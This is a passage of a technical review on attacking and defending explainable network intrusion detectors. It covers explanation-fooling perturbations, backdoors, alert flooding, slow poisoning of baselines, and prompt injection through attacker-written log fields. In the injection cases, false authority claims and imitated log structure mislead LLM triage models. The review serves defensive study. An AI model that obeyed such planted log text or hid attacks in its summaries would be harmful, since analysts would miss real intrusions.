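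El-Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of traffic rules when they repaired altered records to make them obey the protocol. Averaged over all the sizes of change they tested, the repair reduced evasion by 9.7% for FGSM and 14.9% for PGD, relative to the success rates without repair. But the attacks ignored the rules and the records were repaired only afterwards, so an attacker who searched only among valid records would probably evade detection more often than these results suggest. They leave that search to future work, and they did not measure how the rules affect an attacker who must also control the explanation.

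Zhang and colleagues measured whether an image altered to deceive one explainer also deceives others. The table shows how much the altered image's explanation differs from the original's, so a low number means that the deception worked. The explainers are plain gradients; CAM, which uses the network's internal activations; MASK, which replaces parts of the image with noise; and RTS, a separate network trained to predict explanations.

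| Explanation measured | Ordinary PGD | Attack on gradients | Attack on CAM | Attack on MASK | Attack on RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The deception usually failed on explainers that the attack did not target. Their explanations often moved about as far as under an ordinary attack, and sometimes further. Some of the deception did carry over, as images altered to deceive CAM moved RTS's explanation by only 0.13, compared with 0.22 under PGD. A second explainer that the attacker did not expect would therefore often have exposed the attack.

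Zhang and colleagues proposed using several explainers as a defence but did not test the idea, and they point out that an attacker could include all of them in the attack's objective. Attackers who control training have deceived several explainers at once. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) reports high success rates against three explainers simultaneously, with accuracy similar to models built to deceive only one. Noppel obtained a similar result with his image backdoors. These results do not show that an intruder could do the same, because someone who can only send traffic has far less freedom than someone who sets a network's weights.

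The operator also has to know how much explainers disagree when nobody interferes. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared 66 pairs of model-explainer configurations on each of four intrusion datasets. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.26 to 0.31. Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the models, but LIME and SHAP also disagreed when explaining the same neural network, with a correlation of −0.137 on NSL-KDD. An operator who treated disagreement between those two as a sign of tampering would have to investigate many ordinary alerts.

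The protocol-aware versions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed much more closely, with agreement above 0.91 on three of the datasets. Disagreement between these two would be unusual enough to investigate. However, both explain the same network, start from the same kind of reference record and depend on how the score changes between that record and the flow, so a change that fools one is more likely to fool the other.

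## Explaining alerts at the rate at which they arrive

Checking each alert with several explainers, or repairing every artificial query, adds computation to each explanation. A live detector has to explain alerts about as fast as they arrive, and an attacker may trigger some of them to make the detector fall behind.

### How long one explanation takes

In *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, Tolay (2026) measured how much computation TreeSHAP required for three detectors trained on CIC-IoT2023, the laboratory recording that Sharma and colleagues used for their fingerprints. Duplicates made up 54.8% of its records. Tolay removed them before splitting the data, so no test record also appeared in the training set. All three detectors had F1 scores between 0.984 and 0.986 on the test set, which contained about 3.1 million records, 95% of them attacks.

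The experiments ran on a Windows computer with a ten-core Intel Core 7 240H processor and 32 GB of memory. Tolay timed explanations and predictions for one record and for batches of up to 5,000. In the table, the ratio is explanation time divided by prediction time.

| Detector | Benign records flagged | Time for one record | Time per record in a batch of 5,000 | Explanations per second in that batch | Ratio, one record | Ratio, batch of 5,000 |
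|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.97% | 1.3 ms | 1.1 ms | 886 | 25 | 13,026 |
| Random forest | 0.23% | 126 ms | 140 ms | 7 | 9 | 28,217 |
| XGBoost | 0.46% | 3.3 ms | 0.29 ms | 3,399 | 12 | 358 |

The random forest raised the fewest false alarms, but explaining its decisions on 5,000 records took 701 seconds, 476 times as long as for XGBoost. Tolay timed each batch only once, though a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

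The ratios are less useful for planning. The random forest took 14 ms to score one record and 25 ms to score 5,000, so its ratio rises mainly because batching speeds up scoring but not explaining. The decision tree takes about a millisecond per explanation, despite its high ratio of 13,026.

A detector that explains each alert as it arrives also cannot achieve XGBoost's 3,399 explanations per second. At 3.3 ms each, it would produce about 300 per second. Collecting 5,000 alerts before explaining them would take over four minutes at 20 alerts a second. A batch of 100 is a reasonable compromise, since it fills in five seconds and takes 0.35 ms per record to explain.

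TreeSHAP's running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves in a tree and $D$ its depth. Tolay's random forest had 150 trees up to 20 levels deep and took 140 ms. The single decision tree, with the same depth limit, took 1.1 ms, and 150 times that is about 170 ms, close to the forest's time. XGBoost had 300 trees, but they were only up to 8 levels deep. The software probably also contributes to the gap between XGBoost and the forest, because XGBoost's time per record fell elevenfold in batches.

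The type of model alone does not predict how long an explanation takes. The random forest in *XAI-SDN* has 200 trees with no depth limit, yet it needs only 0.5 ms per explanation, 280 times less than Tolay's. Its data contained a single kind of flood that is easy to tell from normal traffic, so its trees were probably much smaller. An operator has to time the finished model on the machine that will run it, and Tolay warns that the figures above do not apply to a small gateway device.

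Tolay also tested how much explanations change when nobody attacks. For 100 records, Tolay slightly varied nine traffic statistics, such as rate and packet size, and kept only variations that left the verdict unchanged and moved the attack probability by at most 0.05. The five top-ranked features usually stayed the same for the decision tree and the random forest, but one of the five typically changed for XGBoost. An alarm triggered by any change in the top five would therefore often go off for ordinary variation, and most often for XGBoost, the detector that is fastest to explain.

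### Choosing which records to explain

An operator who cannot explain every record must choose which ones to explain. Tolay compared four selection rules on a test set that was half benign records and half attacks. Explaining only the alerts reduced the work by about 51% but left every missed attack unexplained. Explaining only uncertain records, those with an attack probability between 0.40 and 0.60, reduced the work by over 99.5% but covered almost no attacks. Combining these two rules covered only a small fraction of the missed attacks, because the detectors had usually rated those attacks as clearly benign.

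The fourth rule explains every alert and every other record that scores above a very low probability threshold. Tolay set each detector's threshold on separate validation data so that 95% of the attacks the detector had missed there scored above it. For XGBoost, the threshold was 0.0065. On the balanced test, the rule then explained 95% of XGBoost's missed attacks and saved 23.5% of the work. On the original test set, where nearly every record is an attack that raises an alert, it saved 2.6%.

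Most traffic on an ordinary network is benign, unlike in either test set, but Tolay's figures can be used to estimate how many flows would be explained there. For XGBoost, the rule selected 76.5% of the balanced test set for explanation. Attacks made up 49.9 percentage points of this and benign records the other 26.6, which is 53% of all benign records in the set. If 1% of a million daily flows were attacks, the rule would select about 537,000 flows, compared with about 14,300 if the operator explained only alerts.

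XGBoost could explain the 537,000 flows in under three minutes in large batches, whereas the random forest, with its own threshold, would take almost 22 hours. Only about 263 of the 537,000 flows, or one in 2,000, would be attacks that XGBoost had missed. No analyst could search through that many explanations, so the extra ones are useful only to an automatic check such as an attribution fingerprint. The rule also requires a set of known missed attacks, which an operator seldom has, and the threshold will gradually become inaccurate as traffic changes.

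An attacker who knows the threshold for explanation can try to score below it. If the operator explains only alerts, a score just under 0.50 avoids both the alert and the explanation. Under Tolay's rule, the score would have to fall below 0.0065, a further drop of 5.0 on the log-odds scale that XGBoost uses. This is an obstacle for evasion attacks that stop as soon as the verdict changes. But 47% of benign records score below the threshold, so an attack that closely imitates ordinary traffic could too. Tolay set the threshold using attacks that had not been altered to evade it, and the 95% coverage applies only to such attacks.

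An attacker could also use the same knowledge to overload the explainer by sending many flows that score between 0.0065 and 0.50. These flows still receive explanations but raise no alerts, so none would appear on the analysts' dashboard.

### The queue at 20 alerts a second

El-Mahmoud and colleagues timed the standard explainers and their protocol-aware versions, which restrict or repair the explainer's queries. The last column shows the fewest workers that could keep up with 20 alerts a second using the protocol-aware versions. A worker is one copy of the explainer that handles one alert at a time.

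| Explainer | Standard version | Protocol-aware version | Workers for 20 alerts a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.01 ms | 6.7 ms | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 ms | 54.6 ms | 2 |
| LIME | 92–127 ms | about 1.7 s | 34–35 |
| SHAP | 0.10–65 ms | 0.25–2.0 s | 5–40 |

The ranges for LIME and SHAP cover three types of detector. El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report the hardware, so these times are not directly comparable with Tolay's.

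If $\lambda$ alerts arrive each second, an explanation takes $s$ seconds and $c$ workers share the load, the backlog grows by

$$\lambda-\frac{c}{s}$$

alerts per second whenever this number is positive. One worker running protocol-aware Integrated Gradients completes $1/0.0546$, or about 18.3, explanations a second. At 20 alerts a second, it falls behind by 1.7 every second and about 6,000 every hour. After the first hour, a new alert waits five and a half minutes for its explanation. If the rate then drops to 10 a second, the worker needs another 12 minutes to catch up.

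LIME, at 1.7 seconds per explanation, needs $20\times1.7=34$ workers. This is a minimum, because alerts arrive in bursts and a system with no spare capacity never recovers from one. The standard versions would need one worker for DeepLIFT or Integrated Gradients, and two or three for LIME. Most of the load therefore comes from the protocol-aware queries, which make Integrated Gradients 78 times slower and LIME 14 to 18 times slower.

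Twenty alerts a second, or about 12 million a week, is far above the usual rate. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) cites earlier work showing that a typical company's security operations centre may receive over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. That averages one alert every 36 seconds, which would keep one protocol-aware LIME worker busy less than 5% of the time. Explanation speed therefore matters mainly during large attacks, when a detector may raise an alert for every flow, and when somebody triggers alerts on purpose.

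### Deliberate alert flooding

Alert flooding is older than explained detectors. *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2013) describes attackers who trigger alerts by sending packets that only look like intrusions. The sensor may lose alerts or stop working, and the analyst can no longer tell real attacks from false ones. In the early 2000s, two tools automated the method by reading the published signatures of a popular free detector. A detector built on machine learning has no signatures to copy, but an attacker can still trigger it with any noisy, well-known attack.

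An explainer gives the flood another target. In *XAI-SDN*, scoring a flow takes 0.0165 ms and explaining it adds 0.5 ms. If the detector explains a share $p$ of its flows, the average time per flow in milliseconds is

$$t(p)=0.0165+0.5\,p .$$

The system could process about 46,500 flows a second if it explained 1% of them, but only 1,953 if it explained 99.14%, the share of attack flows in the test data. A flood that the detector recognises perfectly would therefore cut the system's capacity by a factor of 24 just when traffic is heaviest. The paper calculates the 1,953 figure from separately timed parts and does not measure the whole system under load.

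False alarms also reduce capacity, because the system has to explain them. *XAI-SDN* reports that the detector flagged 0.05% of benign flows in the main test but an average of 5.77% when the data were divided at random. At the higher rate, explaining the false alarms alone would reduce capacity from about 60,600 flows a second to 22,000.

An operator can avoid the worst of this by scoring traffic and explaining alerts on separate machines. A flood then delays the explanations, but the detector keeps raising alerts. The delay can still protect an attacker. If a real intrusion arrives behind 10,000 decoys, one Integrated Gradients worker reaches it after about nine minutes, which may be long enough to steal a file.

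Analysts also have limited capacity. Huang and Zhu (*RADAMS*, 2021) call a flood of alerts aimed at them an informational denial-of-service attack. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries wrong passwords on a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor, and the login alerts draw attention away from the sensor alerts. Their defence learns to make some categories of alert less noticeable so that analysts can finish inspecting the others. In a simulation with modelled analysts, it reduced the risk by up to 20%. They also found that the most destructive floods could take more resources than they were worth to the attacker.

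A slower attack would not strain the explainer. Rammurthy, who heads the security company eScan, argues in the *Financial Express* that attackers could cause hundreds of false alerts over days and weeks until the security team stops responding. He offers no data on how often this happens.

### Defences for a stream of alerts

The following defences are design proposals. The calculations use measured explanation times, but neither Tolay nor El-Mahmoud and colleagues tested an explainer under a flood.

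The first is to use a fast explainer for every alert and a slower check on a random share. At 20 alerts a second, protocol-aware DeepLIFT for all of them and LIME for 5% would take

$$20\times0.0067+1\times1.7\approx1.8$$

workers, so two would be enough. The choice must be unpredictable, or an attacker could send the important traffic when no check is due. Slower methods also remain useful after the event. *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection* (2025), which timed explanations for 3,600 alerts, makes this point about forensic work, where nobody is waiting for an immediate decision.

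Checking a fixed share of alerts becomes unsustainable during a flood, however. At 200 alerts a second, checking 5% with LIME would require 18 workers. If the operator limits the slow checks to one per second, about three workers are enough, but each alert's chance of being checked falls from 5% to 0.5%. Choosing a source at random, then one of its alerts, would keep a single noisy address from taking most of the checks.

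Random checks can also cover flows below a selection threshold. If the operator explains a random share $r$ of these flows, an attacker who sends $n$ of them has at least one explained with probability $1-(1-r)^n$. With $r=1\%$, that probability is 95% for password guessing spread over 300 flows, but only 1% for a theft in a single flow. On a network with a million flows a day, a 1% share is about 10,000 explanations, which one protocol-aware LIME worker could finish in under five hours. The checks reveal an attack only if an explanation looks abnormal.

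Per-source limits cap the number of explanations that one address can use. They work well against a crude flood. *Probabilistic Modeling and Inference for Obfuscated Cyber Attack Sequences* (2018) points out that a script that keeps triggering alerts exposes its address, which an administrator can easily block. The paper warns that such a script is still effective on a machine the attacker has already taken over, because the extra alerts dilute the traces of the original attack. A thousand machines, each limited to one explanation a second, could still request a thousand a second together.

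Limits can even help an intruder who uses up a machine's allowance on decoys and then starts the real attack from it. The operator should therefore group the surplus alerts instead of dropping them, and explain any that differ from the rest of their group. *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes a related safeguard, in which the sensor reduces its output during a flood but keeps the alerts that fit together as steps of a known attack strategy. This requires a good description of those strategies, so it would help least with new attacks.

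A deadline limits how long an analyst waits for an explanation. If it is not ready after, say, five seconds, the dashboard shows the raw evidence instead, such as the number of failed logins, the bytes sent and the matching entries in the server's log. The workers skip alerts whose deadline has passed, so the backlog cannot grow indefinitely. At 200 alerts a second, one Integrated Gradients worker would explain about 9% of them, and the rest would show raw evidence. Raw evidence takes longer to read, but no attack on the explainer can alter it. An attacker could cause a flood of alerts just to switch the explanations off, so the raw evidence has to be good enough to work with.

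Under load, software might also save time by using fewer background records, which would let whoever causes the load influence the quality of every explanation. A fixed minimum number of records prevents this. The records also belong in storage that neither live traffic nor the detector can write to, with a log of every change. Protecting them adds no delay to an alert, and it gives an auditor the original data for the test that Laberge and colleagues proposed.

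### Baselines that update themselves

Background data and fingerprints both describe what is normal, and normal traffic changes. Tolay set the selection thresholds once, from validation data, and did not test them on later traffic. An operator can instead let a baseline update itself. After each accepted flow with attribution $x$ for some feature, the baseline $b$ moves a small step towards it:

$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha\,(x-b).$$

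With $\alpha=0.001$, the baseline moves halfway to a new level in about 700 flows. A new backup service would soon stop causing alarms without anyone intervening.

An attacker can use the same mechanism to move the baseline, which is called slow poisoning. The studies of explained detectors discussed here did not measure it, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of its limits. Suppose the check accepts any attribution within $k$ of the baseline. The attacker supplies a share $q$ of the flows and always sends $b+k$, the highest acceptable value, while the other flows average $\mu$. The two influences balance when

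$$b=\mu+\frac{q}{1-q}\,k .$$

In the linear detector from earlier sections, each failed login has weight 0.5. Let $k$ be 1.0, which allows two failed logins more than normal. An attacker who supplies 10% of the flows moves the baseline by 0.11, less than the effect of one extra failed login. An attacker who supplies 50% moves it by 1.0, and the check then allows four failed logins more than normal. Above 50%, ordinary flows end up more than $k$ below the baseline. If the check also rejects flows that far below, ordinary flows stop pulling the baseline back and it keeps rising.

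Few attackers send half of a network's traffic, but an attacker could easily send half of the traffic to a rarely used service. Separate baselines for each service or device are therefore easier to poison, although they detect smaller anomalies. Limiting how much any one source can contribute to an update keeps $q$ low, at least until the attacker controls many sources.

Operators can detect slow changes to the baseline by comparing it with a frozen reference set. This set contains checked flows, including known attacks, along with their attributions, and is never updated from live traffic. Without this comparison, an operator who accepts any daily update that moves the baseline by at most 1% could let it grow to almost 2.5 times its original value in 90 days, even though no single update looks suspicious.

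The stored flows also help the operator find the cause. If a deterministic explainer gives them new attributions and nobody has updated the model, somebody has changed the explainer or its background data. Explaining 1,000 stored flows would take under a minute with protocol-aware Integrated Gradients and 28 minutes with LIME, so the operator can repeat the check every night.

A frozen set becomes outdated, and the comparison cannot distinguish poisoning from concept drift. The comparison can still trigger a review, in which someone looks for a known network change that explains the difference. After a review, the operator can add a new frozen set and keep the old one, so an attacker who gets past one review still leaves a visible difference from the earlier records.

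### A detector that explains itself

Some of these costs disappear if the detector produces its explanation while it computes the verdict. Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, built such a detector, called XSEC. For each class, such as "benign" or "malicious", it learns ten prototypes, which are typical patterns, and a mask for each one. A mask selects a few input features and hides the rest. A neural network turns the selected features into a point in an abstract space, and the detector measures the distance $d_j$ from that point to prototype $j$. The similarity is

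$$s_j=\log\frac{d_j^2+1}{d_j^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, so a closer match gives a higher value. A final layer computes the verdict from these similarities alone.

For the explanation, XSEC takes the best-matching prototypes of the predicted class, usually three, and adds up their masks, each weighted by its similarity:

$$w=\sum_{j\in\text{best}}s_j\,m_j .$$

Suppose one mask selects failed logins and duration and has a similarity of 3.0, while another selects bytes sent and has a similarity of 1.0. Failed logins and duration then each receive a weight of 3.0, and bytes sent receives 1.0. The masks are the same for every flow, so choosing three of ten prototypes allows only 120 combinations of masks per class. Features that appear only in the same mask receive equal weight, even if the neural network hardly uses one of them. The explanation therefore identifies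 the features available to the winning prototypes, which is less precise than measuring each feature's effect.

Shreekumar and colleagues tested XSEC on five security datasets and reported an average accuracy of 97.33%. The table compares it with conventional neural networks on the data they used for the robustness tests, which were the two network datasets and the phishing sites.

| Dataset | XSEC, accuracy | Conventional network, accuracy | XSEC, false-positive rate | Conventional network, false-positive rate |
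|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 99.15% | 99.42% | 1.10% | 0.95% |
| Network attack types | 99.92% | 99.92% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Phishing sites | 93.85% | 96.10% | 7.10% | 3.80% |

The loss is small for network traffic but considerable for phishing sites, where XSEC raised almost twice as many false alarms. Even the small loss for network traffic would mean about 1,500 more false alarms per million benign flows.

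On a laptop with a graphics processor, XSEC explained the whole network intrusion test set in 4.6 seconds. Integrated Gradients took 28 seconds, LIME 40 and SHAP 294. The test set had between 2,000 and 4,000 records, so XSEC needed between 1.1 and 2.3 ms for each, and one worker could explain at least 400 alerts a second. Plain gradients took only 1.5 seconds but did worse than XSEC in tests of whether the top-ranked features drove the verdict. XSEC, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients all give the same explanation every time for the same model and input.

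XSEC sends no artificial queries, so a scaffold cannot use them to detect when the model is being explained. A dishonest vendor could still train false masks or a backdoor into it. Evidence of its robustness to altered inputs is limited. FGSM, the single-step gradient attack, succeeded against 14.5% of phishing records at a change size of 0.1 and 47% at 0.3. The stronger PGD attack succeeded against 14.7% and 52%. An older prototype-based network was more vulnerable to PGD, with success rates of 38% and 84%, but slightly less vulnerable to the largest FGSM change, at 41%.

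Shreekumar and colleagues also ran an attack meant to change the explanation without changing the verdict. The verdict stayed the same for 99.55% of records, and the cosine similarity between the old and new explanations averaged 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME. The comparison probably exaggerates XSEC's advantage. In their stability test on phishing data, two LIME runs on the same unaltered record shared only 56% of their top ten features, so some of LIME's change would have occurred without an attack. Shreekumar and colleagues say the result does not establish robustness against an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker would try to change which prototypes match best, because those matches determine which masks are selected.

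Their case study also shows how a clear explanation can expose a weak detector. In the network intrusion data, most benign flows have a minimum time-to-live of 31, while malicious flows often have higher values such as 254. This field limits how many routers a packet may pass, and the sender sets its starting value. XSEC ranked the field among the top three features for one benign and one malicious flow, both of which it classified correctly, but it misclassified another benign flow with a value of 254 as malicious. An analyst could recognise this as a quirk of the dataset and ask for a better model, but an attacker who saw the explanation would learn that the detector relies on a value they can change.

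XSEC's masks do not change after training, so concept drift can make them outdated, as it can any other baseline. Shreekumar and colleagues measured repeatability only for a fixed model, so an operator would need a frozen reference set to see how much each retraining changed the explanations.

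## Analysts and language models that rely on the explanations

How much harm a false explanation causes depends on what the analyst knows, what other evidence is available and how much time there is to check the explanation. Most of the attack experiments measure how much the attributions changed, not whether anyone made a different decision.

### How practitioners use explanations

Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023), in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. The participants were seven managers, three engineers, three researchers, two developers, two analysts and one penetration tester, who attacks systems with the owner's permission. The paper lists intrusion detection among the tasks of seven participants. Two researchers labelled the transcripts by theme and resolved disagreements, and a third relabelled some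 interviews. Mink and colleagues do not generalise from this small, varied sample.

The interviewers presented four sample explanations: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar past cases, and the parts of an object's history that influenced the verdict. Fifteen participants thought highlighted features, the equivalent of a feature attribution, would help. Only three had seen them in a security tool before, so most were judging the idea without experience of it.

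Ten participants would use explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine would use them to understand the event. They would also compare the explanation with other information. For example, one engineer would look for identical packets that the detector had not flagged earlier, ask whether the model had changed since, and investigate the old and new traffic. Others wanted to know who was attacking, whether there was a pattern, and which addresses to block, but a feature ranking contains none of this information.

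One manager knew of nobody who reacts to an alert without investigating first. If that is typical, a false explanation can change a decision only if the analyst still believes it after checking the raw data. But the explanation can also influence which data the analyst checks. In the login example, an explanation that emphasises the large transfer may lead the analyst to check the backup schedule. If a backup was due at that hour, the analyst may close the alert without opening the login records, which would make a verdict-preserving attack successful.

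Some participants saw this danger, including an engineer who worried that a wrong explanation could persuade an analyst to dismiss a real attack as a false positive. Yet only four of the 18 participants named resistance to attacks as an important factor in choosing a tool. Another engineer suggested showing how colleagues had prioritised similar alerts. An attacker could exploit this by first flooding those colleagues with similar alerts so that they dismiss them.

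Interviews record what people say they do. An analyst near the end of a busy shift may check less than these accounts suggest.

### Experiments on trust

Some of the clearest evidence that a misleading explanation can change a decision comes from outside security. For *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) asked 47 law students which features a model should use to predict whether a defendant released on bail will flee or reoffend. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, and produced three explanations of it as lists of if-then rules.

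In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the classifier's own rules or one of the explanations, chosen at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| Rules shown to the participant | Agreement with the classifier's verdicts | Participants who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
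| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so one answer changes a percentage by about ten points, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 9% and 88%.

The misleading explanations named the wrong features but predicted the classifier's verdicts almost perfectly. This is possible when features overlap. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's simplest proof, two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value. The classifier $B$ uses only $x_2$ and the explanation $E$ uses only $x_1$:

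$$B(x)=\mathbb 1[x_2\ge 0],\qquad E(x)=\mathbb 1[x_1\ge 0].$$

$B$ and $E$ agree on every record, so the explanation has perfect fidelity by this measure, even though it never mentions the feature that the classifier uses. Many flow features also overlap, so a buyer who tests an explanation only by how well it predicts the detector's verdicts could accept one that names the wrong features.

The experiment tested students rather than intrusion analysts. The students judged a whole model from one set of rules, with no individual cases to check, which is closer to a customer auditing a scaffolded detector than to an analyst triaging one alert with access to the packets behind it. Race and gender also gave the students a strong reason to reject the model, and few traffic features would provoke a similar reaction. In a small follow-up, six students could explore different explanations of the same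 model interactively, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result fits the view that further evidence protects the reader.

People may also trust an explanation without examining its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites experiments in which participants took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. It describes a neuroradiology study in which detailed, fluent reasons from GPT-4, a language model, led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

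Rajhans, who wrote the attack study with Khawarey, tested explanations on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a security background in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026). Each participant triaged 16 simulated alerts, four with each of four styles of explanation. The counterfactual style described what would change the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a threat list. The hybrid style showed a confidence bar, with written reasons available on request.

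| Style | Correct decisions | Average time | Trust score (0–100) | First judgments changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 | 12% |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 | 23% |

The form of the explanation affected what participants decided. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

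The study does not establish how well participants resisted bad advice, because Rajhans does not report how often the system's recommendations were wrong. Some of the higher accuracy may have come from following good recommendations more often. The trust score is also hard to interpret. Rajhans calls it "trust calibration", but it comes from a questionnaire about trust in automation, whereas calibrated trust would be high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. If the explanations had been false, the most trusted style might have been the most harmful.

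Rajhans did not falsify any explanations. A search found no controlled study from 2025 or 2026 that adversarially manipulated explanations and measured the effect on security analysts. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) designs a trial of trust signals with 25 students and 15 practitioners but leaves running it to future work. *PROVEX* (2025), which describes an explained intrusion detector, also leaves its study with analysts to future work.

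An experiment on falsified explanations would need more data than Rajhans collected. Suppose analysts wrongly dismiss 10% of attacks when the explanation is honest and 20% when it is false. Detecting that difference by the usual statistical standards would take about 200 judgments of real attacks under each condition. Rajhans had 96 judgments per style, including judgments of false alarms.

### From attributions to sentences

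Software increasingly turns a feature ranking into sentences before an analyst sees it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) says that one of the main barriers to using explanations is that their formats don't match analysts' working concepts, and it suggests using language models to translate the explanations into terms analysts use. It cites the PAIEL framework, which adds protocol details and other context to the model's prompt. Analysts judged PAIEL's explanations more accurate and more useful than those of a baseline model.

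*eX-NIDS* (Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar design. It takes flows that a detector has already labelled malicious, extracts context from them and adds threat intelligence (published knowledge about attackers and their methods). A language model then explains why the detector flagged each flow. The language model does not decide whether to raise the alert, so its errors affect only the explanation, unless someone also lets it close alerts.

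*HiFi-XAI*, by Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues (2025), combines a language model with a CVAE, a type of autoencoder that identifies the features behind a verdict. Awasthi and colleagues report that the CVAE consistently found more influential features than SHAP and LIME did for five anomaly detectors. This comparison concerns fidelity to the detector, which is whether the selected features matter to its verdict. The team also ran the system on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small, inexpensive computer.

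The sentences also have to be faithful to the selected features, which calls for a separate check. One simple measure is the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features the text mentions. If $T$ is the set of those features, the share is

$$C=\frac{\sum_{i\in T}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

In the two-feature example, failed logins have an attribution of 0.60 and bytes sent 0.20. A text that mentions only the large transfer has a coverage of 25%, so a program could reject it and ask for another. The program should also check that the text gives the right direction for each feature, since a text could mention the failed logins but wrongly describe them as reassuring.

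No check of this kind can detect false attributions. In the scaffolded version of the same detector, failed logins have an attribution of 0 and bytes have 0.80, so the text about the large transfer now has a coverage of 100%. The language model has described the false explanation faithfully, and its text is probably more convincing than a bar chart.

### Text that the attacker chooses

A flow record consists mostly of numbers, which an attacker can influence but can't use to write a sentence. Logs, however, can contain text that the sender chose, including web addresses, the names that browsers report for themselves, domain-name queries and attempted usernames. In the login example, the intruder can write a short text into the server's log with every failed attempt. If a language model reads that log for context, the text becomes part of its prompt.

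A language model may treat an attacker's text in a log entry as an instruction, which is called prompt injection, or as evidence about the event. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested both possibilities with gpt-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. For each condition, they generated 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and added the attacker's text to one field of each malicious entry. They asked the model to classify each entry, summarise it or recommend a response.

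Pandey and Bhujang tried four kinds of text. Direct commands to the model never changed a classification, and commands disguised as encoded data failed in every task. False claims of authority and text that imitated the structure of the log or an analyst's note worked much better. The table gives their success rates. For summaries, success includes cases where the model left out the attack or played it down.

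| Task and kind of text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted data | Marked, with suspicious phrases removed | Marked, with a restricted choice of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
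| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The experiment did not test malicious entries without added text, but the failed attacks partly make up for this. The model never classified an entry with a disguised command as benign, so it probably would not have missed such entries without the added text either.

The average success rate across all four kinds of text fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted answers. Two of the four kinds hardly ever worked, and an attacker would not choose them. For the other two, the average fell from about 51% to 24%.

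The summaries are the most worrying for an analyst who relies on written explanations. Without a defence, text that imitated the log's structure succeeded in 96% of cases. The model never explicitly called the event benign, so an operator who monitored only for false "benign" labels would have missed all of them.

Newer models may resist better, and the differences between models are large. *LogJack* (2026) planted text in cloud logs that eight models read while debugging software, a different task from alert triage. The text hijacked Llama 3.3 70B in 86.2% of 160 trials, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The trials for each model used only 32 different texts, five times each, so a different text might still hijack Sonnet. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time in a task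 where they never succeeded. An operator therefore has to test the model that will read the logs.

### When the model closes alerts

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, let language models close alerts and counted the attacks that analysts never saw as a result. The experiment simulated a 200-person company with 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Earlier stages of the system combined weak signals into alerts. Two Google models, the smaller Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the larger Gemini 4, then received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and instructions to treat every field as untrusted data.

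Even without planted text, the models closed alerts about real attacks. The table covers 73 attacks in one simulated run. The earlier stages had detected 39 of them. The limited version could close an alert only if the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stages had rated the risk below 0.9.

| Final stage | Attacks that reached analysts | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost |
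|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 53% | 32.7 | – |
| flash-lite | 30% | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| flash-lite, limited | 38% | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 37% | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that either model removes about 90% of false positives without mentioning that it also discards 31% to 44% of the attacks the system had already found. A buyer judging claims about automated triage needs both numbers, measured on attacks that the vendor did not use to tune the product.

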